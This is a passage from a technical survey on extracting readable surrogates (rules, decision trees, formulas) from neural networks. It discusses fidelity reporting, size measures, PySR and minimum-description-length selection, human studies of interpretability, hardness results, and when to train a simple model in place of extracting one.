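When features are correlated, different surrogates can also be equally faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give a proof with two features that are always equal in the data. The model answers "yes" when x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate answers "yes" when x₁ is at least zero. The surrogate has 100% fidelity on the data but uses the wrong feature. If x₂ is a person's race and x₁ is something harmless, the surrogate makes a discriminatory model look acceptable.

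They tested whether this would deceive people, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse. One of its rules classifies African American men who don't pay rent as risky. They wrote the model itself as a set of rules so that some participants could judge it directly.

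Next they extracted three sets of rules from the model and controlled which features each could mention. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of the extracted rule sets, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
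| The model itself | 100% | included | left out | 9.1% |
| First rule set | 97.3% | left out | left out | 70% |
| Second rule set | 98.9% | included | included | 10% |
| Third rule set | 98.2% | left out | included | 88% |

The three rule sets are about equally faithful, but two of them led most students to trust a model that nearly everyone rejected after seeing it directly. The students had been warned that the rules showed correlations, not causes. With only about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

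The misleading rules could leave out race and gender because other features in the records carry much of the same information. Ordinary test data preserve these correlations, so they detect the problem poorly. A better test is to change only the race in each record and run the model and the surrogate again. The surrogate's answer can't change, so any change in the model's answer reveals an influence that the rules omit. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other participants explore different rule sets interactively, including how the model treats each race, and only one of them trusted the model.

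These rules were designed to mislead. But the instability of extracted trees suggests that a method could also produce a misleading surrogate by accident, if several sets of features fit the model's outputs about equally well.

### What to report with a fidelity score

A reader can judge a claim that a surrogate matches a network if the report includes:

- the exact network in the comparison, with any changes to it before extraction, such as linear layer normalization or rounded activations
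- the formula for fidelity, and whether it counts inputs, positions or whole sequences
- the source and number of the test inputs, and whether any of them helped to fit or choose the surrogate
- the score of the best constant answer on the same inputs
- separate scores for each possible answer, and for the inputs on which the network is wrong
- a confidence limit on the disagreement rate, including when the test found no disagreements
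- results on longer, rarer or deliberately altered inputs, and any counterexamples from a targeted search
- the predicted and observed effects of interventions on internal states, or a statement that the claim covers outputs only
- the number of repeated extractions, how many different surrogates they produced, and how often those surrogates agreed with each other

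## Measuring brevity and choosing how much fidelity to trade for it

A longer surrogate can nearly always match its network more closely, so a fidelity score is hard to judge without knowing the surrogate's size. That size depends on what one counts and on the target language.

### One function, many sizes

The function "at least two of x1, x2 and x3" has an exact surrogate in each of these forms:

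| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| M-of-N rule | 1 rule, 3 conditions |
| If-then rules | 3 rules, 6 conditions in all |
| Decision tree | 5 tests, 6 leaves, average path of 2.5 tests |
| Decision diagram (a tree whose branches can rejoin) | 4 tests |
| Formula with only +, − and ×: x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 − 2x1x2x3 | 19 nodes |
| Formula that can also use ≥: x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 | 7 nodes |
| Python | 1 line |

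The average path assumes that all eight inputs are equally common. Every row has 100% fidelity, and adding a single operation to the vocabulary shortens the formula from 19 nodes to seven. The lengths of the seven-node formula and the five-test tree can't be compared directly, because nodes and tests are different units. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) studied how representation affects the size of real surrogates. They took if-then rules that another method had extracted from neural networks and compared how compactly decision tables and decision diagrams represent the same credit decisions.

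Measures of size can also conflict within one language. Suppose a tree's first test settles 90% of inputs, and the other 10% go through seven more tests. The average path is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 tests, but the tree can have 129 leaves. Schaaf and colleagues equate average path length with the average number of conditions per rule after converting the tree to rules. The two are equal only if each rule is weighted by the share of inputs it covers, since a plain average over the 129 rules is nearly eight conditions. Average path length is the better measure for following individual predictions, and the number of leaves is better for checking the whole tree.

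The size of a rule set also depends on what its conditions can express. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Kliegr modified a method that sorts numerical features into fixed ranges before learning rules from data. He used the original numbers to adjust the boundaries in each rule, then deleted rules and conditions that had become unnecessary. Across 22 data sets, this reduced the total number of conditions by 53% on average, with about the same accuracy.

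For formulas, Cranmer argues that the simplest expression is the one its user can interpret most easily, which isn't always the one with the fewest nodes. His example is the dilogarithm, a special function that is commonplace to particle physicists but very unusual to people who study fluids. PySR therefore lets users change how much each node adds to an expression's size. The package by Tan and colleagues counts a sine or an exponential as 3, so sin(x) has size 4 instead of 2. Under the default settings, a constant adds 1 whether it is 2 or 8569.2.

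### Size hidden inside a line

Lines of code are an even looser measure, because one line can refer to a large table, like the one with over 22,000 entries in Huang and colleagues' five-line sorting program. A table that scores every pair of tokens in a language model's 50,000-token vocabulary would have 2.5 billion entries and still take up one line. A line can also call a function that nobody has explained, such as the MLP in the bracket programs or the trained grammar parser in some of the programs for attention heads.

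One solution is to report two sizes, the number of lines and the number of learned values they refer to. Another is to convert everything to bits. Choosing a named pattern from a library of 16 takes four bits. If each entry of the sorting table could take one of 16 values, the table would need 88,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, far more than the five lines of code around it. Someone who found a rule behind the entries could replace the table with something much shorter, but until then the program is only partly readable.

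### Metafeatures for text and behaviour

A surrogate can also become more faithful at the same size if its conditions use better concepts. Ramon and colleagues, who group words or Facebook "likes" into broader categories, tested this in 2021 on nine data sets with thousands of features each. A single feature applies to so few people or posts that a rule about it covers very little. Their method builds the categories, which they call "metafeatures", and then the tree:

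1. Use matrix factorization to find groups of features that tend to occur together.
2. Assign every original feature to exactly one group.
3. For each person, compute the share of their active features that falls in each group.
4. Grow a decision tree on these shares to imitate the classifier, which still uses the original features.

They chose the number of groups, between 10 and 1,000, by its effect on fidelity on held-out data. They limited every tree to a depth of five, which allows at most 32 rules of five conditions each. These are five of the nine results:

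| Data set | Original features | Fidelity of a constant answer | Fidelity with original features | Fidelity with metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, popularity of pictures | 190,991 | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Libimseti, gender of users | 166,353 | 55.5% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Facebook, gender of users | 5,357 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Movielens1m, gender of users | 3,883 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
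| 20news, posts about atheism | 41,356 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

In Ramon and colleagues' experiments, using metafeatures instead of the original features improved the tree's fidelity on eight of the nine data sets. The average gain over all nine was 6.05 percentage points. Flickr and Libimseti account for about 70% of the total gain, and the other seven data sets gained 2.4 points on average. On Flickr, the tree with the original features was hardly better than always answering "no". The fidelity of always answering "no" is an estimate from the share of each class, since Ramon and colleagues made the classifier answer "yes" about as often as "yes" occurs in the training data.

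These tests used a logistic regression classifier, which adds up one weight per feature, rather than a neural network. The method uses only the classifier's answers, so it would work the same way on a network.

Part of the improvement comes from moving size from the tree into the definitions of the groups. On Flickr, 30 groups cover all 190,991 features, an average of about 6,400 each, yet a test on one group counts as a single condition. People usually interpret such a group from its most heavily weighted features. Ramon and colleagues assume that the groups are meaningful.

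Categories made by experts avoid this problem, but they don't always suit the classifier. On Facebook, 50 such categories raised fidelity from 75.1% to 77.7%, a smaller increase than the automatic groups produced. On Movielens1m, 18 expert categories lowered it from 75.5% to 71.5%, about the same fidelity as always giving the same answer.

### Setting a size limit

After settling on a count, researchers must still choose a surrogate from the Pareto front. The simplest way is to set a maximum size and take the most faithful surrogate within that limit. Ramon and colleagues justify their limit with research suggesting that people rely on a few simple rules when making decisions. For formulas, PySR's *API Reference* gives a default maximum size of 30. Users can also restrict parts of a formula, for example by forbidding a cosine inside another cosine. This restriction would have excluded one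 of the five "laws of gravity" that Vafa and colleagues obtained.

A fixed size limit does not depend on how quickly fidelity rises with size. On 20news and one other of the nine data sets, deeper trees were barely more faithful than shallow ones, so a much smaller tree would have been enough. Similarly, some networks needed only a few of the rules NN2Rules extracted for high fidelity, while others needed most of them. Huang and colleagues instead set a minimum fidelity and took the shortest program that reached it, but this could rule out a program half as long with fidelity just below the threshold.

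A size limit does make the choice of rules a precise optimization problem. Bonasera and Carrizosa take candidate rules from a trained collection of decision trees and choose among them by integer programming, which optimizes decisions that have to be whole numbers. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if the rule is in the final list and 0 if it isn't. They base their method on the set partitioning problem, whose standard form is

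minimize the total cost of the chosen rules, such that every training example satisfies exactly one of them

The penalty for a rule can be the number of examples on which it disagrees with the original model. Limiting the list to K rules adds one constraint, that the variables sum to at most K.

Suppose the examples fall into four groups, A to D, and there are five candidate rules. The rules for A alone, for D alone, and for B and C together make no errors. A rule for A and B makes two errors, and so does a rule for C and D. Without a limit, the best list uses the three error-free rules. With a limit of two rules, the best list uses the other two and makes four errors. A method that started with the most accurate large rule, the one for B and C, could not cover the remaining groups with one more rule, because no single rule covers both A and D.

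Bonasera and Carrizosa contrast their approach with an earlier method, FIRE, which offers no direct control over the number of rules. They reported in 2024 that their lists were competitive with other methods in predictive performance and fidelity. Integer programs can take a very long time to solve on large data sets, but taking the candidate rules from existing trees keeps the search smaller. To use the method on a neural network, researchers would first have to train a collection of trees to imitate it, which adds a second source of disagreement between the rules and the network.

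### PySR's score

PySR can also choose a formula by how much each additional node reduces the error. It compares each formula with the next shorter one on its list:

score = ln(error of the shorter formula ÷ error of this one) ÷ number of extra nodes

The list from the graph network trained on a 1/r² force shows how this works. The scores below treat the six published rows as the complete list:

| Size | Error | Score |
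|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0888 | none |
| 12 | 0.0687 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula of size 18, which has the right form, also has the highest score, by a small margin over size 16.

The highest-scoring formula can also be much too crude. In a sample output from PySR, replacing a constant with x0 × x0 reduces the error from 42.35 to 3.44 and adds two nodes, for a score of 1.26. To beat this score, a longer formula would have to cut the error by a factor of more than 3.5 for each node it adds. By default, PySR therefore picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list.

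This default rejects a correct formula if a longer one has less than two-thirds of its error, perhaps because the longer one also fits a few of the network's mistakes. If Tan and colleagues used the default, that could explain why PySR found the right formulas for most of a language model's arithmetic but selected longer ones.

The score also depends on which other formulas the search found. If PySR had missed the formula of size 18, the formula of size 20 would score 0.18 instead of 0.01, although it would be the same formula. Reading the whole list is safer than accepting the automatic choice.

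### Minimum description length

Minimum description length is a principle from information theory that measures size and errors in the same unit, bits. Suppose one person wants to send another the network's yes/no answers to n inputs that both of them have. The sender can transmit the surrogate, followed by a list of the inputs on which it is wrong. The receiver runs the surrogate and reverses its answer on those inputs. The principle is to choose the surrogate that makes the whole message shortest:

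total bits = bits for the surrogate + log₂ C(n, k)

Here k is the number of errors, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. The logarithm appears because identifying one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. The receiver also needs k, but sending it takes about ten bits for 1,000 inputs, whichever surrogate the sender uses.

Compare a 60-bit surrogate that is wrong on 5% of inputs with a 200-bit surrogate that is wrong on 1%:

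| Surrogate | Total for 1,000 inputs | Total for 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits, 5% wrong | 60 + 282 = 342 | 60 + 54 = 114 |
| 200 bits, 1% wrong | 200 + 78 = 278 | 200 + 14 = 214 |

The longer surrogate is better for 1,000 inputs and the shorter one for 200, although each one's error rate is the same in both cases. The longer one takes 140 extra bits to describe, once, and saves about 0.2 bits on every input, so it becomes the better choice at roughly 690 inputs. For 200 inputs, the longer one is worse than having no surrogate, because sending 200 yes/no answers directly takes only 200 bits.

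So the choice between the two depends on n, the number of answers the surrogate has to account for. When people learn a model from data, n is the size of the data set. In extraction, researchers can have the network label as many inputs as they like. If they let n grow without limit, they will always end up choosing the most faithful surrogate, however long it is. They therefore need a reason for the n they choose. For example, they could set it to the number of decisions that a bank wants the surrogate to explain.

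The result also depends on how one encodes the surrogate. With 30 yes/no features, specifying a condition's feature and required value takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits. If we ignore the structure of the rules, 60 bits can encode about ten conditions and 200 bits about 34. With the 190,991 features of the Flickr data, each condition takes about 18.5 bits, so 60 bits can encode only three.

Each condition takes fewer bits to encode with metafeatures, but the receiver also needs the group definitions. Assigning every Flickr feature to one of 30 groups takes about 940,000 bits. The data set has 100,000 pictures, so sending the classifier's answers directly would take at most 100,000 bits. By this measure, the metafeature tree is a short description only for someone who already knows the groups.

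### Whether people find shorter surrogates easier to use

All of these sizes stand in for the effort a person needs to understand a surrogate, and experiments with people only partly support them. The surrogate's form matters as well as its length. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues measured how accurately, quickly and confidently inexperienced users could use decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of rules for credit scoring. The participants were most accurate with decision tables and also preferred them. But Lage, Chen and colleagues note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) that people in a 1992 study of games preferred trees to tables.

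Lage and colleagues tested which kind of complexity makes rules hard to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had used them to recommend food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each participant did three tasks:

- predict the system's recommendation
- check whether a given recommendation fits the rules
- decide whether a change in one observation would make a difference

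The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts the rules defined, and how often terms recurred. They measured accuracy, response time and how easy people found the rules to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was the same for all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

Defining a concept once and reusing its name can reduce the number of conditions in a program, but the reader then has to learn the concept, so a lower count does not necessarily mean the program is easier to understand. The effect on the reader probably depends on whether the concept is familiar. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes helped them predict a program's output faster. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

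*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Half of those with a model saw its formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every test apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

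In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online guessed what price the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they did not follow the model more closely than the others did on typical apartments, even though its predictions were more accurate than their own.

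The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct these errors than people who saw only the predictions. A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In a later analysis of both experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

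Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a formula got better at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Someone who gives a surrogate to decision-makers may therefore help them more by flagging unusual inputs than by removing another condition from the surrogate.

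## When a short surrogate exists, and when to train a simple model instead

However good the extraction method is, some networks have no short surrogate in a given target language. The parity of 20 bits is "odd" if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a network computes this perfectly and someone wants a decision tree that does the same. Every path through the tree has to test all 20 bits, because changing an untested bit would change the right answer without changing the tree's. Such a tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. In Python, the function takes one line:

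```python
odd = sum(bits) % 2 == 1
```

Growing the tree gradually doesn't reveal this. A leaf is right on exactly half of the inputs that reach it unless the path to it tests every bit, so every tree with a depth of 19 or less has a fidelity of 50%, the same as a constant answer. Even a fidelity of 75% takes more than half a million leaves. Someone who tried only small trees might conclude that the network had learned something too complicated to describe, when the only problem was using a tree to describe it.

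No language, though, can give most functions a short description. There are 2^1,048,576 yes/no functions of 20 bits, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 descriptions shorter than a million bits, so all but a tiny fraction of these functions need a description almost as long as the full table of answers. Trained networks are exceptions because their weights already describe them. The 277 weights and biases of the Adult Income network take up about 8,900 bits at 32 bits each, so that network has a fairly short description, though not necessarily one a person can read. Boix-Adserà therefore expects extraction to succeed only if the trained weights have structure the method can exploit.

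### The difficulty of finding and checking rules

Even if a short surrogate exists, finding it can take too long. Zhou cites a 1996 result by Golea that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, and so is learning rules directly from data. So training a network first doesn't generally avoid the problem. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and extraction can still be quick for a particular network.

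Checking extracted rules is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A false rule always has a counterexample that is quick to verify, but no known method quickly confirms every true rule.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of q clauses, such as "x1 or not-x2 or x3", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. No known method does this quickly for every list. Write clip(z) for z limited to the range from 0 to 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. The network then works as follows:

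1. For each variable x, compute clip(2x − 1), which is 1 when x is 1, and clip(1 − 2x), which is 1 when x is 0.
2. For each clause, add up the values of its three terms and clip the sum.
3. Output ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

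The same network shows why finding the smallest exact surrogate is hard. Wurm notes that if the puzzle has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere, so its smallest surrogate is the constant zero. If the puzzle has a solution, constant zero is not an exact surrogate. A method that always found the smallest exact surrogate quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This holds for any target language in which a constant is the shortest expression.

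Wurm proves the same result for M-of-N rules, for rules about weighted sums of inputs, and for networks with on/off units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. However, one of the proofs for on/off networks is of little use for understanding extraction. Its rule has an arbitrary logical formula as its condition and an impossible conclusion, so the rule holds only if nothing satisfies the condition. The difficulty comes entirely from the rule, and the proof would work with any network. The proof for ReLU networks is more informative because its rule is simple and the difficulty comes from the network.

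### What access to the weights adds

Boix-Adserà proposed a general theory of these problems in 2024, based on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. In PAC-learning, an algorithm receives random inputs with their labels and has to find a function that gives nearly the same labels. In PAC-distillation, it receives random inputs and the complete source model, including the weights if the model is a network.

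Let F be a class of source models, such as networks, and G a class of surrogates, such as trees. An algorithm distils F into G with error ε and failure probability δ if, for every model f in F and every distribution of inputs, it returns a surrogate g in G such that

Prob[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, where error(g) = Prob[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

The error is 1 minus the fidelity. Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm can label inputs with the model and then learn from those labels without using the weights. The theory is about when distillation is easier.

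Being able to choose the network's inputs is sometimes enough to find a short surrogate. Suppose a network takes 100 yes/no features and only five affect its answer. Finding those five from noisy random examples is thought to take on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations. With queries, we can start from two inputs that get different answers and change half of the features in which they differ. The network's answer to the new input shows which half to keep searching. After about seven queries, the two inputs differ in a single feature, which must affect the answer. Repeating the search finds the other four, and 32 more queries fill in a complete table of answers. The method doesn't use the weights, so it works for any architecture.

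Decision trees are harder. According to Boix-Adserà, finding a small tree remains NP-hard in general even with queries. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, the best known query algorithm takes a number of steps on the order of

d² × s^(log log s)

for d features and a tree of s nodes, with the error held fixed. Learning from random examples takes d^(log s) and may return a much larger tree. With 100 features and about 1,000 nodes, these come to roughly 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰, if we set the unknown constants in the exponents to 1. The query algorithm is much faster, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial in s.

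### Finding a tree in the activations

Boix-Adserà gets down to polynomial time by using the network's activations and making an assumption about them, the linear representation property. Write φ(x) for the list of all the hidden units' outputs on input x. The property holds for a quantity g(x) if some list of weights w, no longer than a bound τ, gives

w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x

For a decision tree, the quantities are the partial paths from the root. Consider a tree that tests x1, then returns x2 if x1 is true and x3 if it is false. Its partial paths include "x1", "not x1", "x1 and x2" and "not x1 and x3". The assumption is that a weighted sum of activations can reproduce each of these as a 0 or a 1. The algorithm has two phases:

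1. **Search.** Start with the empty path. Use a linear probe to test whether the activations represent it, and extend each path that passes by one more condition in every possible way. Probe the longer paths, and continue to the maximum depth.
2. **Assembly.** For each surviving path, estimate how much more often the network answers "yes" than "no" on inputs that satisfy it, as a share of all inputs. Then use dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and combines their solutions, to find the best tree made from these paths.

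The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of such paths with small weights. The proof gives an upper limit on this number that depends on τ, the size of the activations and the length of the paths.

In the example, the path "x1 and x2" covers a quarter of all inputs and always leads to "yes", so it scores +1/4. The path "x1 and not x2" scores −1/4. A tree's fidelity is half the sum of 1 and its leaves' absolute scores, which here is (1 + 4 × 1/4) ÷ 2 = 100%. A tree that tested only x1 would have two leaves that each score 0, so its fidelity would be 50%.

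A method that picks one test at a time would therefore reject x1 as the first test. It would start with x2 or x3, either of which gives 75% fidelity, and end up with five tests instead of three. Dynamic programming avoids this by comparing whole trees, and the probes make the comparison feasible by discarding most candidate paths.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 yes/no features, with five trees for each depth. This version kept a fixed number of the best-fitting paths at each level. These are some of the 2024 results:

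| Depth of tree | Paths kept per level | Paths probed | Share of all possible paths | Agreement with the true tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all five |
| 4 | 10 | 6,023 | 0.009% | 74% to 88% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all five |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% for four, 97% for one |

The activations evidently help, since the search recovered nearly every tree after probing a tiny share of the possible paths. But these networks had learned functions that were small trees by design. A network trained on real data may violate the assumptions in several ways:

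- It may not compute a small tree at all, as with parity.
- It may compute one without representing the partial paths linearly, since networks can produce the same outputs by different computations.
- Its inputs may be pixels or continuous measurements, whereas the theorem requires yes/no features. A path made of conditions on single pixels would also mean little to a reader.
- Its inputs may be far from uniformly distributed. The guaranteed running time then doubles with each level of depth, so it is polynomial only for shallow trees.

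A user can detect failure by measuring the fidelity of the extracted tree, but a low score doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Boix-Adserà considers using linear representations more important than the tree algorithm, and suggests applying the same idea to more expressive target languages. Huang and colleagues' 2026 decompiler also relies on the weights and on an assumption about the network, in this case about layer normalization, but it isn't guaranteed to find a short program.

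### How many inputs distillation needs

Boix-Adserà calls a class of models perfectly distillable into a class of surrogates if some algorithm can reach any fidelity short of 100%, with any required confidence. If the inputs are finite in number, every model then has an exact copy among the surrogates, and an algorithm with unlimited computing time can find it without any sample inputs. If the inputs are infinite but can be listed one by one, as strings can,

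n = ln(1/δ) ÷ ε

inputs are enough. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, that is 300 inputs, however complicated the models and surrogates are.

No finite-state machine can recognize balanced brackets of every length, but for any maximum length, there is a machine that is correct up to that length. One can draw 300 strings from the distribution of interest, find the longest, and build a machine that is correct up to its length. That machine can err only on longer strings. If these made up more than 1% of the distribution, the chance that all 300 samples missed them would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

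The result doesn't limit the computing time or the size of the surrogate, so the surrogate may be long. It also doesn't apply when every permitted surrogate is wrong on some inputs, as is usual under a size limit. The aim is then to get close to the best permitted surrogate, and Boix-Adserà constructs a case where this takes a huge sample. The inputs come in pairs, the source model always outputs "no", and every permitted surrogate outputs "yes" for exactly one input in each pair. The best surrogate outputs "yes" for the rarer one, so finding it requires knowing how common each input is, which even perfect knowledge of the model doesn't reveal. Coming within one percentage point of the best surrogate takes at least a quarter as many samples as there are possible inputs, or about 270 million with 30 yes/no features. Most real problems are probably much easier, but the example shows why a short,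 imperfect surrogate needs a realistic sample of inputs even when the network is fully known.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should train a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. If a simple surrogate matches the network perfectly, it can replace the network. If the match is imperfect, the surrogate misdescribes the network on some inputs, and a person affected by a decision can't be sure that it describes their case correctly. Bonasera and Carrizosa describe after-the-fact explanation in high-risk fields as controversial, and observe that researchers have gradually shifted towards models that are interpretable by design.

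The objection is most convincing when someone can still choose which model to use, which an auditor usually can't. If a bank's network has already rejected thousands of applicants, training a more readable model won't explain those rejections. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, lists several uses for rules extracted from an existing model. An experienced user can read them to predict where the model will fail on new cases, or to find kinds of input that the training data barely covered. Engineers can also compare the rules with a specification of what the system should do. Diederich considers this about halfway to verification, because it doesn't prove that the model itself meets the specification. Diederich also concedes that large sets of rules with many conditions explain little or nothing, so an audit still depends on finding a short surrogate.

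Another reply is that the network may be needed to find the simple model, even if it is unnecessary afterwards. On tasks that suited networks, TREPAN's trees and Frosst and Hinton's soft trees were both more accurate than similar trees trained directly on the true labels. Zhou argues that if another method is more accurate than a network on some problem, people should use that method instead.

A third reply to Rudin is to accept that the surrogate is imperfect and limit the damage. If a network gives the right yes/no answer on 95% of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 98%, the surrogate's accuracy must be between 93% and 97%, which may be good enough to replace the network. If the network stays in use, both can be run on every case and any disagreements sent to a person. This catches every case where the surrogate's outcome differs from the network's, but not those where the outcomes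 match for different reasons. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, rules with 98% fidelity hid the model's use of race, so agreement on outcomes doesn't fully answer Rudin when the reasons matter.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

A surrogate meant both to explain a network and to replace it faces what Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. On a test input that the network gets wrong, the surrogate's rules can copy the network's answer, which lowers their accuracy, or give the right answer, which lowers their fidelity.

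For example, suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and a surrogate compares with it as follows:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees | 89 | 6 |
| Surrogate disagrees | 1 | 4 |

The surrogate has 95% fidelity and 93% accuracy because it corrects four of the network's errors and makes one of its own. Raising its fidelity to 100% would bring back the four errors and remove the one, lowering its accuracy to 90%. Raising its accuracy to 100% would lower its fidelity to 90%.

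Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. If all five disagreements were on cases that the network got right, the surrogate's accuracy would be 85%, and fixing any of them would improve both scores. Zhou had run into this conflict in earlier work on extracting rules from a group of networks, where one configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another gave the reverse. Zhou proposes dropping one of the two scores, depending on whether the rules are meant to replace the network or to explain it.

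### Choosing between extraction and a simple model

These results and arguments suggest the following order of work:

1. Find out whether anyone needs to know what this particular network does, because it has already made decisions or will go on making them. If so, go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, train simple models directly on the true labels, in whichever target languages suit the data. If one is about as accurate as a network, use it and stop.
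3. If the network is clearly more accurate, have it label additional realistic inputs and train the simple models again. Compare them with those from step 2 at the same size, by accuracy on true labels. Use the best one if it is accurate enough. If none is and the network has to be used, continue to step 4.
4. Run some cheap tests before extraction. Change one input at a time to see how many of them affect the answer. If every change to a yes/no input always reverses the answer, the function is parity or its opposite. For a model that reads sequences, also test longer inputs than it was trained on, since good performance there suggests a short program.
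5. Choose a maximum size and a minimum fidelity, both based on how people will use the surrogate. Then try at least two target languages. Access to the weights widens the choice of methods, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues found in 2023 that most methods for extracting rules from feedforward networks suit shallow ones. For a deep classifier with meaningful input features, a method that only queries the network is often the easier start.
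6. If a surrogate meets both limits, test its main claims on the network itself, for example by changing only a feature that the surrogate ignores. Keep a record of the inputs on which the two disagree.
7. If no surrogate meets them, try a narrower range of inputs or a single component of the network, and state that limit along with the result. If people are entitled to reasons for each decision, as rejected loan applicants are in the United States, the failure is an argument for replacing the network with the best simple model from step 2 or 3, even at some cost in accuracy.
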